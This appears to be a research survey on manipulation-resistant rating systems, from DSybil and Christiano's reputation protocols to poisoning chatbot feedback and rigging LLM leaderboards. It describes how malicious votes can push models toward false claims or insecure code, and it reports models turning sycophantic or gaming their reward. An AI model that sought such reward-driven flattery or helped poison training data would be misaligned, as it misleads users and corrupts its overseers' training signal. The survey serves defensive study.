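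The limiter bounds net damage over all items but not the damage to any single item. An attacker could give helpful ratings to hundreds of films and then use all the influence this earned to push one film. Resnick and Sami chose this deliberately. They contrast it with a voting rule that permanently limits how far each participant can change the outcome, and so never lets a well-informed participant earn more influence. But a seller might gladly give a hundred honest ratings to make a single dishonest rating effective. The bound for linear recommenders leaves a similar gap.

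The guarantee also covers only immediate damage, the change in a prediction right after a rating arrives. A rating can also do harm later by changing how the recommender interprets other people's ratings. An attacker can calculate this effect in advance because a recommender usually applies a well-known formula. Traders in financial markets can sometimes mislead other traders and profit from their mistakes, but this is difficult because people's reactions are hard to predict. Resnick and Sami considered delayed damage a serious threat to recommenders and left it for future work.

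When each rating is measured against the prediction just before it, copying gets no credit. If an honest rater has already moved the prediction to 0.6, a fake account that repeats the same opinion leaves it at 0.6 and gains nothing. But the rule also gives raters an incentive to race to enter public information first, as Kutty and Sami acknowledge.

Yu and colleagues object that fake accounts can win this race. If an attacker knows that a story will become popular, the fakes can all vote for it first. They get credit for moving the prediction in the right direction, although the honest voters would have moved it there an hour later. The limiter counts these votes as help to Ann and so allows the fakes to do some harm, even though she gained very little from them.

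### DSybil's trust rules

Yu and colleagues designed DSybil (2009) so that voters gain no influence from backing a recommendation that already has enough support. It is meant for sites such as Digg, where each story is either good or bad to a given user, and the user wants to read some good ones but doesn't need to find them all. It doesn't work with star ratings, so it would not suit Netflix or Amazon.

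DSybil uses only positive votes and keeps a separate record of trust for each person who receives recommendations. Every account starts with zero trust in Ann's record. A story is "overwhelming" if the accounts that voted for it have enough trust in total, here set at 1. Each time Ann wants something to read, DSybil recommends any overwhelming story, or a random one if there are none. It then uses her opinion of the story to update the trust of those who voted for it:

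- If the story was good and was not overwhelming, the voters with zero trust share 0.5 of "seed trust" equally. DSybil then doubles the trust of every account that voted for the story.
- If the story was bad, it halves the trust of every account that voted for it.
- If the story was good and overwhelming, nobody's trust changes.

Suppose Eva and Finn are honest users who share Ann's taste, and an attacker controls two fakes. The table shows four stories that Ann reads, with everyone's trust after each:

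| Story | Who voted for it | Their total trust | Ann's opinion | Eva | Finn | Fake 1 | Fake 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | All four | 0 | Good | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 2 | Eva and both fakes | 0.75 | Good | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | Eva, Finn and Fake 1 | 1.25 | Good | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 4 | Both fakes | 1 | Bad | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The fakes earned trust by voting for the first two stories. Fake 1's vote for the third was correct but earned no trust, because the story was overwhelming and Ann was going to get a good recommendation anyway. The fakes then used their trust to get a bad story recommended, and lost half of it as a result. Their total trust is now only 0.5, so their two votes would not be enough to make another bad story overwhelming.

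Withholding trust for unneeded votes matters because such votes are easy to cast. If DSybil increased trust after every good story, an attacker with a million fake accounts could have them all vote for stories that were obviously going to be popular. After a few dozen such votes, each account alone would have enough trust to make a bad story overwhelming, so the attacker could cause about a million bad recommendations.

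The rule can also stop honest voters from gaining trust, as it does with Eva and Finn on the third story. An attacker can exploit this by adding votes to good stories until their support is overwhelming, which Yu and colleagues call a choking attack. The harm is limited because Ann still gets a good story each time.

Yu and colleagues show that several plausible changes would make DSybil much weaker. If trust grew by a fixed amount instead of doubling, the number of bad recommendations could rise in proportion to the number of fake accounts. The same could happen if DSybil picked the most trusted story when none was overwhelming, because a group of fake accounts with a little trust each could repeatedly push a bad story to the top. A trial period for new accounts wouldn't help, because a fake account could complete it by voting for ten good stories and then start cheating. Ann wouldn't benefit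 from those ten votes, because DSybil would ignore them during the trial.

### A loss that grows with the logarithm of the attack

The expected number of bad stories that Ann reads is at most a constant times D × log M, written O(D log M). M is the largest number of fake accounts that vote for any one story. D is the smallest number of honest users with Ann's taste whose votes together cover a sizable share, such as 60%, of the good stories. DSybil works without being given D, M or the identities of these D users. The constant depends on what fraction of the available stories are good.

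The bound holds because each user's trust can double only a limited number of times. Whenever one of the D users votes for a good story that is not overwhelming and Ann reads it, that user's trust doubles. A user's first share of seed trust is at least 0.5 divided by the number of voters, and no account's trust can exceed 2. The trust of each of the D users can therefore double at most about log₂(4(W + M)) times, where W is the largest number of honest voters on any story. After that, their votes alone can make a story overwhelming.

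The fakes cannot accumulate much trust either. A good story that is not overwhelming adds less than 2 to the total trust of its voters, and a bad story that is overwhelming removes at least 0.5. The trust the fakes gain from one good story is therefore enough for fewer than four overwhelming bad stories.

Yu and colleagues found at most 30,720 honest voters on any Digg story. With that many, each of the D users can double at most 22 times against a million fake votes per story, and at most 36 times against ten billion. An attack ten thousand times as large therefore raises the bound by only about 64%. Yu and colleagues also prove that, apart from constant factors, no algorithm can do better than D log M in the worst case, even if honest users could vote against bad stories.

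DSybil benefits far more from a few people who vote regularly for years than from a crowd of occasional voters. If every honest user had ten identical copies, the bound would fall only slightly. If each honest user instead voted on ten times as many stories, about a tenth as many users would cover the same share of good stories, and the bound would fall by about nine-tenths.

### Ten billion fake votes on Digg

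Yu and colleagues calculated what the bound would mean on Digg, using nearly 45 million votes by 496,622 users on 36,103 stories between August 2007 and July 2008. The average story had 1,239 votes. They assumed that only 1% of users shared Ann's taste, so about 12 of those votes were useful to her.

Even so, fewer than five of these users were enough to cover 60% of the stories. It would have taken about 240 users if everyone had voted equally often, but voting is very unequal, and a few enthusiasts cover much of the site. D remained at about five when Yu and colleagues removed the 100 heaviest voters, so the result didn't depend on a handful of extreme cases.

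In the calculation, Ann reads 20 stories a day for nearly a year, choosing each day from 100 good stories and 100 bad ones. Without recommendations, half of what she read would be bad. With DSybil and an attacker who could cast ten billion fake votes on each story, about 12% of her recommendations would be bad. That would fall to about 6% if she had used DSybil for a day before the attack began, and to about 4% if she had used it for a month. Using DSybil before the attack helps because honest voters can gain trust before they have to compete with fake ones.

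These percentages are upper limits for the worst attack, so an actual attack might do less harm. In simulations, having every fake account vote for every bad story had no effect, because those accounts never earned any trust. Two more elaborate strategies did some damage but stayed below the limits. With no attack, 1.3% of recommendations were bad, because some honest users had different tastes from Ann's.

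The calculation depends on favourable assumptions. Digg displayed no negative votes, so Yu and colleagues had to treat every story in the data as good and invent the bad ones. Ann's 20 stories a day come to more than 7,000 a year, which gives DSybil a lot of feedback. The bound limits the total number of bad recommendations but not when they occur, so a new user could receive most of them in the first few weeks and leave. Someone whose taste hardly anyone shares would also get little help.

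### Christiano's reputation protocol

In both the influence limiter and DSybil, Ann has to receive advice from the same accounts many times before she can learn which ones to trust. But on a large marketplace, she may never again see a reviewer whose advice she once followed. *Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* (Christiano, 2014) proposes a protocol for communities in which most people have never dealt with each other. Its goal is for honest members to do almost as well as if they had known from the start which other members were honest and had dealt only with them.

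The protocol answers yes-or-no questions, such as whether Ann should try a restaurant she has found. It keeps a table of the probability that it will recommend each possible interaction, with every entry starting at 1. After each interaction, it learns how good the result was and adjusts the table:

new probability = (1 − J − C) × old probability + J

Under the protocol, J is high for pairs that should deal with each other more, and C is high for pairs that should deal with each other less. If the old probability is 0.8, then J = 0.1 and C = 0 raise it to 0.82, while J = 0 and C = 0.1 lower it to 0.72.

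A learning algorithm chooses J and C by searching for ways of dividing the community that would have improved past results. If a group of honest users would do better by keeping to themselves, then joining them to each other and cutting them off from everyone else would improve the results, and the algorithm tends to find such adjustments. Because it keeps making small changes that are close to the best available, it cannot miss a large improvement for any group.

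The guarantee applies to every possible group at once, so several groups with incompatible tastes can use the same system. For each honest group, the total benefit falls short of the ideal by at most a constant times

ρ × (N × T²)^(1/3)

where N is the number of participants, including restaurants or other items, T is the number of interactions, and ρ is the largest possible gain or loss from one interaction. If there are k interactions per participant and a share α of the participants are honest, the shortfall per honest participant is about ρ × k^(2/3) ÷ α, which doesn't depend on the size of the community.

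Suppose half the participants are honest and the constant is 1. If ρ is the largest possible gain or loss, the average shortfall per interaction could be 0.2ρ after 1,000 interactions each and 0.02ρ after a million. After only eight it could be ρ, so the guarantee would be worthless. Christiano estimated that, with plausible figures, the protocol would need tens of thousands of interactions per user, and that better bounds might reduce this to hundreds. He also proved that no protocol can bring the total shortfall below a constant times ρ × √(N × T), because honest users must have some bad experiences before they can tell who is dishonest.

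This is weaker protection against mass-produced accounts than DSybil offers. The damage can grow roughly in proportion to the number of fake accounts, whereas DSybil's bound grows only with its logarithm. Christiano acknowledges his bounds are "not tight enough to discourage such an attack". He suggests each user could pay a deposit large enough to cover any harm they might do, and get it back if their interactions go well. The protocol would also be hard to run on a large site, because a central computer must repeatedly solve an optimisation problem over every pair of participants.

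### Learning from other people's complaints and praise

Christiano's doctoral thesis, *Manipulation-resistant Online Learning* (2017), extended the approach to systems that choose between several options. Suppose a marketplace learns which merchants to recommend from buyers' reviews, and a dishonest merchant pays for good reviews. An ordinary learning algorithm will start to recommend that merchant. It has done what its designers asked by finding a merchant with excellent reviews, but honest buyers are worse off.

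Christiano's algorithm compares several rules for choosing a merchant. For each rule, it learns separately which users' experiences should count, favouring those for whom the rule seems to work well. Fake buyers could try to exploit this, but a rule influences decisions only for the users whose reports count in its favour. If fake buyers praise a dishonest merchant, the algorithm learns to recommend that merchant to the fake buyers. When it tries recommending the merchant to honest buyers, they report bad experiences, and it learns to stop. Similarly, if fake buyers complain about a good merchant, it learns to disregard their complaints when making recommendations to honest buyers.

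The extra loss per user, compared with what honest users could have achieved by pooling their data, is roughly √(k × α), where k is now the number of decisions per user and α is the share of users who are manipulative. If half the users are manipulative and each user has 100 decisions, the extra loss is about 7, where one completely wrong decision counts as a loss of 1. For a user with a single decision, it is about 0.7, so that user gets little protection.

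Information about friendships can improve the bound considerably. In this version, α is the share of honest users' links that lead to manipulative users. In the earlier example with a million users and 1,000 hijacked accounts, α is about 0.1%, and the extra loss for a single decision falls to about 0.03, ignoring constant factors. The attacker could add any number of fakes that were friends only with each other, and the loss would stay the same. Social-link defences struggled in the same example, but Christiano's algorithm can do better because it also learns from what happens to honest users after they follow a recommendation.

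### Feedback the attacker does not control

These systems all judge advice by what someone reports after following it, so they fail if the attacker also controls the reports. In the influence limiter and DSybil, the reports come from Ann herself. Christiano's guarantees cover only users who report their experiences honestly. An attacker with a thousand accounts can corrupt the recommendations those accounts receive, but this doesn't harm Ann as long as her trust in others is based on her own reports.

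The protection disappears if a site keeps one trust score per account and computes it from everybody's ratings. Suppose one fake account moves a film's prediction from 0.5 to 0.6, and the attacker's other accounts then supply the rating that counts as the truth. The first account earns credit each time this happens. In the simple version of the limiter, it could go from a credit of 0.001 to full influence in about 80 films without helping anyone.

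A site that wants to make the same recommendations to everyone therefore needs people whose opinions it has good reason to trust, such as its own staff or a panel it has recruited and checked. Resnick and Sami allow the recipient to be a group whose members all get the same recommendations, so such a panel could take Ann's place. But the panel's taste would decide whose ratings counted. Users who disagreed with it would lose influence even if they were honest, and a bribed panel member could do far more harm than an ordinary fake account.

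The recommender also gets no feedback on items that nobody sees. If fake accounts bury a good film, Ann never watches it and never finds out that their ratings were wrong. Kutty and Sami deal with this by raising the predictions for a small random share of items enough that Ann will look at them. Her opinions of these items let the recommender estimate how accurate raters are about items that it would otherwise hide. The drawback is that she sometimes gets recommendations for items she is predicted to dislike.

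The reports must also arrive before the attacker does much harm. Christiano's protocol assumes that each interaction's result is known before the next one begins. If a thousand interactions happen at once, the protocol cannot use any of their results until all are over, and the possible loss grows in proportion to their number. A film takes two hours to watch, but a buyer may need months to find out that a well-reviewed appliance is unreliable, and the accounts that recommended it keep their influence in the meantime.

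## Where ratings of language model outputs differ from ratings of items

Most chatbot responses have only one reader, so defences that compare several people's ratings of the same item have little data to use. The table shows what some of the defences rely on and whether raw chatbot feedback provides it.

| Defence | What it relies on | Does chatbot feedback provide it? |
|---|---|---|
| RDMA and similar features | Many ratings of each item | No, most responses have one rating or none |
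| PCA VarSelect and other comparisons of profiles | Users who have rated the same items | No, for the same reason |
| CopyCatch and SynchroTrap | Accounts that act on the same object at about the same time | Partly, since accounts may share IP addresses but not responses |
| SumUp and Iolaus | Friendships between users | Rarely, though Meta runs chatbots inside its social networks |
| Fees, phone checks and proof of personhood | Something that is hard to supply for many accounts | Yes |
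| PORE | Many recommenders, each trained on a small sample of users | In principle, but at great expense for a language model |
| Influence limiter and DSybil | Reports from the person who received a rater's advice | No, since votes change one model for everyone |

### What developers do with the votes

OpenAI and Anthropic both reserve the right to train on users' votes. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, a thumbs-up or thumbs-down allows the company to train on the entire conversation, even if the user has opted out of training. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* says that the company stores the whole rated conversation for up to five years and may train on it. These terms do not specify how much the votes count.

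Meta has been more specific. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, describe 15 versions of the model behind the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. They trained models to predict how users would react to a response, for example whether they would give it a thumbs-up or continue the conversation within ten minutes. In a small study, these two predictions largely agreed with Meta's main reward model, which had learned from trained annotators' comparisons. Nie and colleagues still decided against training the chatbot directly on predicted reactions, for four reasons:

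- Users often gave no thumbs-up to an early clarifying question and saved it for the final answer. The thumbs-up predictor therefore favoured long answers over questions.
- Many thumbs-ups came at the end of a conversation, where thanks and compliments are common, so training on them would encourage flattery.
- The ratio of thumbs-ups to thumbs-downs differed greatly between tasks, such as romantic role-play and image generation. A predictor could do well by recognising the task without judging the response.
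- The predictors relied too much on signs of the user's mood earlier in the conversation and too little on the quality of the last response.

A reward model based on user traffic scored responses from the chatbot's twelfth version higher than the older version's 70.7% of the time, but one based on internal traffic did so only 43.7% of the time. The twelfth version also used emojis much more, and in a week-long test with real users, engagement depth fell by 2.9%. Meta now tries to keep reward-model win rates below 65%. It uses predicted thumbs-ups and continuations only as extra scores when it selects responses to train on.

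All four biases can occur even when raters are honest. Sincere votes can therefore resemble a campaign for longer answers or more flattery, which makes a real campaign harder to recognise.

### Turning responses into items

To calculate item averages or compare users, an operator has to group responses and treat each group as an item. Responses could be grouped by topic, behaviour (such as recommending a product) or model version.

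Suppose a chatbot receives 1,000 honest votes on its answers to questions about sleep, and 70% are thumbs-ups. Twenty of the answers recommend a supplement called Zelo, and only 8 of those get a thumbs-up. Zelo's maker then has 30 accounts each give a thumbs-up to an answer that recommends it.

| Group | Honest votes | Thumbs-up rate without the attack | Thumbs-up rate with the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
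| All answers about sleep | 1,000 | 70.0% | 70.9% |
| Answers that recommend any product | 200 | 60.0% | 65.2% |
| Answers that recommend Zelo | 20 | 40.0% | 76.0% |

The attack can't be seen in the largest group, where chance could easily change the rate by a point. The change is ambiguous in the second group and obvious in the third. But the operator would need a reason to create a group for Zelo. If it instead tested 10,000 possible groups, each with a 1% false-alarm rate, about 100 would look suspicious by chance.

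Even finding the right group doesn't show which accounts are fake. If everyone voted once, the 30 fake votes look the same as those of the 8 honest users who liked the recommendation. The fake votes have also moved the average so far that RDMA would flag the 12 honest users who disliked it, as with a rarely rated film.

Grouping can also create a signal when there is no attack. Suppose these are the thumbs-ups for two versions of a model:

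| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Programming | 640 of 800 (80%) | 164 of 200 (82%) |
| Role-play | 100 of 200 (50%) | 416 of 800 (52%) |
| Both tasks | 740 of 1,000 (74%) | 580 of 1,000 (58%) |

Version 2 did better on both tasks, but its overall rate is 16 points lower because most of its votes came from role-play. An operator who grouped votes only by version might conclude that someone was trying to lower version 2's rating. Given how much Meta's ratios differed between tasks, this could easily happen in practice.

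Comparing users is no easier. If there were 20 equally popular topics, two people who had each rated ten responses would have about three topics in common. With 10,000 topics, they would have only about a 1% chance of sharing any. Using broader topics increases the overlap, but the two people still rated different responses. If one gave a thumbs-down to a wrong answer and the other gave a thumbs-up to a right one, they may not disagree about anything.

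An operator could avoid grouping by showing the same responses to several people, but honest people often disagree about these too. Nie and colleagues had three annotators judge which of two responses was more engaging. Trained reward models matched the choice of one randomly picked annotator only about 60% of the time, but over 70% of the time on pairs where all three agreed. When the question is this subjective, disagreeing with other raters is weak evidence of dishonesty.

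Results from real users' votes depend heavily on how the conversations are grouped. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, classified more than 500,000 interactions that users of Anthropic's chatbot Claude had rated. They looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions, for example by confirming a conspiracy theory or scripting messages to a partner. These conversations had a higher thumbs-up rate than average. But where there were signs that a user had acted against their own values, the rate was well below average, since many of these users expressed regret.

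An operator who saw only the first result might mistake an honest preference for a campaign. Sharma and colleagues also point out that each rating applied to a whole conversation and came from a user who chose to vote. This makes it hard to tell which response the user liked, or what users who didn't vote would have thought.

The operator doesn't have to choose the groups in advance. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) use the preference data itself to find the features that explain people's choices. They do this with a sparse autoencoder, a neural network that describes each text by a few features from a large set. Reddit users preferred informality and jokes, which annotators in two other datasets disliked. Users of LMArena, a site where the public compares chatbots, tended to vote against refusals, often in favour of toxic content. Relabelling the harmful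 examples in the LMArena data improved safety by 37% without reducing general performance.

This could reveal a behaviour that nobody had thought to look for, although a campaign of a few hundred votes might be too small to produce a feature of its own. Because sites differ, an operator also can't use someone else's data to define normal voting.

### Raters who write the prompt

A shilling attacker normally has to rate items already in the catalogue, but a chatbot user can ask for the response he wants to rate. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) tested what an attacker could achieve this way as an ordinary user, able to write prompts and vote but not to edit the responses or the training data. The attacker's prompts led the model to give his preferred answer some of the time, and his votes rewarded it for doing so.

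Hillel and colleagues ran most of their experiments on Zephyr-7B, a small open model with about 7 billion parameters, and checked the results on Qwen 2.5-7B, another model of that size. In the standard set-up, they trained the model on 200 malicious votes and 1,800 ordinary ones, using a method that learns directly from thumbs-ups and thumbs-downs. They then questioned the model without the attacker's special prompts.

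In one test, the model had to choose between a true and a false statement about an invented animal. It chose the false one 5% of the time before the attack and 51% or 65% afterwards, depending on the kind of prompt the attacker used. Random guessing would give 50%, so the weaker attack removed the model's preference for the truth without creating a clear one for the falsehood. In a similar test with false financial news, the rate rose from 34% to about 81%. Votes for insecure code led the model to write it in 60% of open-ended programming tasks.

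Adding honest feedback did little to weaken the attack. With 100 malicious votes and 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the false financial news 73% of the time. Hillel and colleagues found that success depended mainly on the number of malicious votes, not on their share of the total. They suggest this is because ordinary votes are about other things and so don't cancel the malicious ones. The invented animal is similar in this way to a film that nobody else has rated. Recommender researchers measure an attack's size as a percentage of the genuine profiles, and a developer who did the same could underestimate the danger.

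The attack also barely changed the model's score on a general knowledge test, so a developer who checked only overall ability would have missed it. Similarly, Lam and Riedl's attacks on MovieLens hardly changed the average prediction error.

The effects were much weaker when the model had to answer questions in its own words. With 1,000 to 5,000 votes, up to 40% of them malicious, it did not repeat the claims about the animal or the financial news. In a preliminary test with 10,000 votes, half of them malicious, it gave false answers 16% of the time. An attacker is unlikely to supply half the votes on a popular chatbot. Insecure code was easier to promote, perhaps because the model could already write it and training only had to make it do so more often.

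The training method also mattered. With direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from pairs of responses, Hillel and colleagues report 11% for the forced choice about the animal and 5% for open-ended answers. These effects look far smaller than those of the first method, though Hillel and colleagues call them comparable.

Hillel and colleagues' experiments show that votes alone can change a model's outputs for every user. The experiments are weaker evidence about how many votes it would take to change a commercial chatbot, because the feedback was simulated, the models were small, and companies may have safeguards that outsiders cannot test.

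An attacker who writes the prompt also leaves evidence in it. If a user tells the chatbot to praise Zelo and then gives the result a thumbs-up, a developer can read the conversation and see that the vote may mean only that the chatbot followed instructions. Meta discards prompts that are very similar to others to make its training data more varied, which would probably also remove many copies of a repeated attack prompt. It would remove fewer if the attacker varied the wording and the subject.

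### One model for every user

Detectors such as UnRAP and FRAUDAR look for items that many suspicious accounts have rated. A voting campaign on a language model's outputs targets a behaviour, such as praising a certain company, rather than an item in a catalogue. The attacker could vote on responses about cars, jobs and share prices that have only the praise in common.

Training can also spread a behaviour to situations in which nobody voted for it. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* describes an accidental case. OpenAI had applied certain rewards only when a model was told to adopt a "Nerdy" personality. During training, the model mentioned goblins and gremlins increasingly often under that instruction, and its mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without it. By contrast, the false claims in LLM Hypnosis spread poorly to open-ended questions. Neither developers nor attackers can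 easily predict how far the effect of a vote will reach.

In user-based prediction, a fake profile has little influence on people whose tastes differ from those it imitates. A chatbot normally serves everyone from the same model, so the damage isn't limited to people with similar tastes. In some recommenders, a user's own ratings also help protect her. DSybil judged voters by her opinions alone, and in a linear recommender the false data usually lost weight as she rated more items. With a shared model, strangers' votes affect her however carefully she votes.

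Personalisation could restore some of this protection. Movva and colleagues predicted preferences better when they gave each annotator separate weights for subjective features. If a chatbot adapted to its users in this way, an attacker's votes might mostly change the responses his own accounts receive, though the shared part of the model would still be open to attack.

### Effects that appear only after training

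A shilling attacker can log in as an ordinary user and see whether his item has moved up the list. Votes on a chatbot have no effect until the developer trains and releases a new model, and even then the attacker may not know whether the developer used them. This makes it hard to improve an attack by trial and error. But the developer also has to wait to see the effect, and may discover it only when people are already using the new model.

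OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) shows how this can happen without any attack. For an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, OpenAI added a reward based on thumbs-ups and thumbs-downs. Automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway.

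OpenAI rolled out the new version over a Thursday and Friday. By Sunday it was clear that the model had become too eager to please. For example, it validated users' doubts and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began restoring the old version on Monday, which took about a day. Its early assessment was that several changes had together caused the problem, and that users' votes had probably made it worse.

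It took about two days to recognise a problem that affected conversations of all kinds. A bias towards one sleep supplement could go unnoticed for much longer, because few users would encounter it and fewer would find it odd.

The delay also makes the influence limiter hard to apply, because the limiter has to compare the prediction before and after each rating. To measure exactly how one vote changed a language model, the developer would have to retrain the model without that vote.

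Some developers have shortened the delay between collecting feedback and releasing a model trained on it. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor, a company that makes programming tools, trains its Composer model on users' reactions and can release a new version every five hours. An attacker could find out within a day whether an attempt had worked, but Cursor could also notice and reverse the damage sooner.

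Cursor's model Composer once began asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because Cursor's reward did not penalise it for code it never wrote. Jackson and colleagues noticed this by monitoring how often the model edited code, and changed the reward. Cursor also runs automated tests before each release, but general tests can miss a narrow change, as they did in LLM Hypnosis.

### Evidence that recommender datasets lack

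Most of the recommender experiments used little more than users, items and star ratings. A chatbot's operator can also read each rated prompt and response, and may know when each account voted, which IP address it used and how its owner paid.

Anthropic has used such information to find coordinated accounts that were copying its models. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), three Chinese AI companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude to train their own models. Many of the prompts looked harmless individually, but the pattern became clear when hundreds of accounts sent tens of thousands of variations aimed at the same narrow ability. One group of accounts also shared payment methods and sent synchronised requests. The accounts were not always easy to link, because one network mixed the copying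 requests with requests from unrelated customers.

This is encouraging for detecting coordinated raters, but a voting campaign could be far smaller. The fraudulent accounts averaged more than 600 exchanges each, while the standard experiment in LLM Hypnosis used 200 malicious votes in total. Such a campaign might not be detectable from volume or repetition.

Privacy protections can also remove some of the evidence of coordinated rating. Anthropic separates feedback from the user's ID before using it, and does not combine it with the user's other conversations. OpenAI takes steps to reduce the personal information in its training data. These measures protect people who vote on conversations about their health or their work. But a researcher with only the separated votes could not tell whether 200 of them came from 200 people or from one. A check for coordinated raters would have to run before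 the developer removes the ID, or use a code that links an account's votes without revealing whose they are.

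## Detecting and discounting coordinated raters of language models

A developer who knows which votes came from the same account can judge each vote partly by the account's other votes. Researchers have tried this with simulated trolls and with voters on a chatbot leaderboard. Others have looked for ways to combine votes that limit the damage from false ones without identifying who cast them.

### Scoring by user and by example

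Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, trained a classifier at Meta to recognise unsafe messages, using labels from a mixture of "helpers" and "trolls". They simulated the trolls, so they knew which labels were false. They took 200 messages that paid workers had already labelled, gave about ten to each simulated user, and had half the users mislabel 80% of theirs.

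To find the false labels, they divided the data into parts, trained a classifier on all but one part, and used it to predict the labels in the part left out. Scoring by example removes each label that disagrees with the prediction. Scoring by user removes all labels from users whose labels disagree too often. A combined method removes those users and then any other labels that disagree. A softer version scores each label by combining its agreement with the prediction and the average agreement of the same user's other labels.

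A user's record over many labels is stronger evidence than a single disagreement. If the predictions are right 80% of the time, they disagree with 20% of a helper's labels and 68% of a troll's. A troll is then 3.4 times as likely as a helper to disagree with the predictions on a given label, and about 336 times as likely to disagree on seven labels out of ten.

The table shows the final classifier's error rate. Guessing would give 50%. "Gaslight" trolls post only unsafe messages that are hard to recognise, and mark them all as safe.

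| Method | No trolls | Ordinary trolls | Trolls who mark everything safe | Gaslight trolls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 4% | 31% | 21% | 21% |
| By example | 5% | 19% | 20% | 31% |
| By user | 6% | 23% | 20% | 38% |
| By user and example | 5% | 12% | 10% | 28% |
| Softer version | 4% | 15% | 17% | 30% |
| Perfect removal of troll data | 4% | 8% | 6% | 5% |

The combined method did best against ordinary trolls, with an error rate of 12% compared with 19% for scoring by example. Scoring by user alone did worse than either because it also discarded the trolls' correct labels. The combined method found 83% of the troll examples, but 46% of the examples it removed were not troll examples.

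All the methods that removed labels made matters worse against gaslight trolls. Ju and colleagues suggest this was partly because the data contained no correctly labelled messages of the same kind for the classifier to learn from. The campaign in LLM Hypnosis had the same advantage, since nobody else had voted on the invented animal.

Cross-checking also works only if most labels are correct. In the main test, half the users mislabelled 80% of their messages, so 60% of all labels were still correct. If most had been false, the classifier would have learned to label messages as the trolls did and flagged the helpers.

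Ju and colleagues then used conversations from BlenderBot 3, Meta's public chatbot. Paid workers judged 527 messages from 81 conversations, and the softer user-based method found the bad ones more accurately than scoring each message individually. This is evidence that people who send one bad message tend to send others. But the test provides no evidence about false ratings, because it measured the quality of users' messages to the chatbot rather than their feedback on its answers.

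### Likelihood tests on chatbot voters

LMArena, formerly called Chatbot Arena, shows each visitor two responses from unnamed models and asks which is better. It ranks the models with the same formula that reward models use for comparisons. Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, worked with the site's team to estimate how many false votes would change the ranking. In simulations based on 1.67 million real votes, moving the fifth-ranked model to first place took 3,127 false votes. The site's team knew of no actual attempts to manipulate the ranking.

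Their first test for suspicious accounts uses only a model of honest voters. It multiplies the probabilities of all the account's votes under that model, then simulates many honest accounts with the same number of votes. The test flags the account if fewer than 1% of the simulated accounts have a product as low or lower.

If honest voters choose a weak model in 30% of its comparisons, the probability that an honest account chooses it four times out of four is 0.8%. That is the least likely sequence of four votes, so the test flags an account that does this. But if honest voters choose a model 70% of the time, choosing it every time is the most likely sequence, so the test would never flag someone promoting that model on those votes alone.

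A likelihood ratio, which Hurley and colleagues used to detect fake profiles, avoids this problem by also modelling the attacker. If the attacker always votes for the target model and honest voters choose it 70% of the time, each vote for it multiplies the ratio by 1 ÷ 0.7, and the ratio passes 100 after 13 votes. It would take 4 votes if honest voters chose the model 30% of the time, and 44 if they chose it 90% of the time.

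These counts assume that the account votes only on pairs that include the target. Huang and colleagues also considered attackers who vote on other pairs to look normal. Their first test could identify an attacker who voted randomly on those pairs, because honest voters usually prefer the stronger model. An attacker who followed the public ranking easily avoided detection by this test.

Their defense was to add random noise to the ratings the site publishes. An attacker who copies the published order then makes mistakes that honest voters don't, since honest voters don't know which models they are comparing. Suppose model X really beats model Y 60% of the time, but the noise makes Y appear to win 60%. Each of the attacker's votes for Y multiplies the likelihood ratio by 1.5, and each vote for X divides it by 1.5. On average, the ratio passes 100 after about 57 votes on such pairs. More noise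 speeds up detection but makes the public leaderboard less accurate.

Few accounts vote that often. The 477,322 users in the data had cast an average of 3.5 votes each. An attacker with 900 accounts could cast all 3,127 votes at about that average. A test at the 1% significance level could also flag up to about 4,800 honest users. If it flagged that many and also caught all 900 fake accounts, only about 16% of the flagged accounts would be fake.

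An attacker's other behaviour might reveal more than the votes. The target appears in only a small share of comparisons, so in the simulation the attacker had to request 206,000 pairs of responses to cast those 3,127 votes. Divided among 900 accounts, that is about 229 pairs each, with votes on only three or four. A site can limit how many pairs an account views without voting, although some honest visitors also do this.

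Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, tried these and other defences on simulated attacks:

- Suspending accounts that gave the same verdict many times in a row removed 80% of the simplest attack's effect, even when the limit was 100 repetitions.
- The likelihood test detected two attacks well. After one of them was adapted to look more normal, the detection rate fell to about 20%, while the attack lost less than 15% of its effect.
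- Discarding votes against a clear favourite works even if an attacker has many accounts, but the two strongest attacks still raised a model by six or seven places under the strictest setting. Under the loosest, they raised it by nine or ten.

The last defence also has a serious drawback, because it discards honest votes. If model A has beaten model B in 75% of past comparisons and the filter's threshold is 70%, the filter discards every new vote for B, including those from the quarter of honest voters who prefer it. If the old estimate was wrong, new votes can't correct it.

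### Genuine preferences on chosen prompts

All these tests are based on which response a voter preferred. Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *Leaderboard Hacking*, showed that a campaign can consist entirely of votes that honest people might have cast. They took a public set of about 100,000 LMArena votes and added copies of genuine votes from the language in which a chosen model ranked highest. Adding up to 10,000 copies raised models by as many as 15 places, and as few as 500 changed some models' ranks.

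Suppose a model wins 16 of 20 comparisons in Hungarian and 450 of 1,000 in other languages, for an overall win rate of 45.7%. If someone adds 200 comparisons in Hungarian and the model also wins 80% of those, the overall rate rises to 51.3%. The added votes match what Hungarian speakers prefer, so a test that compares votes with honest preferences would not detect them.

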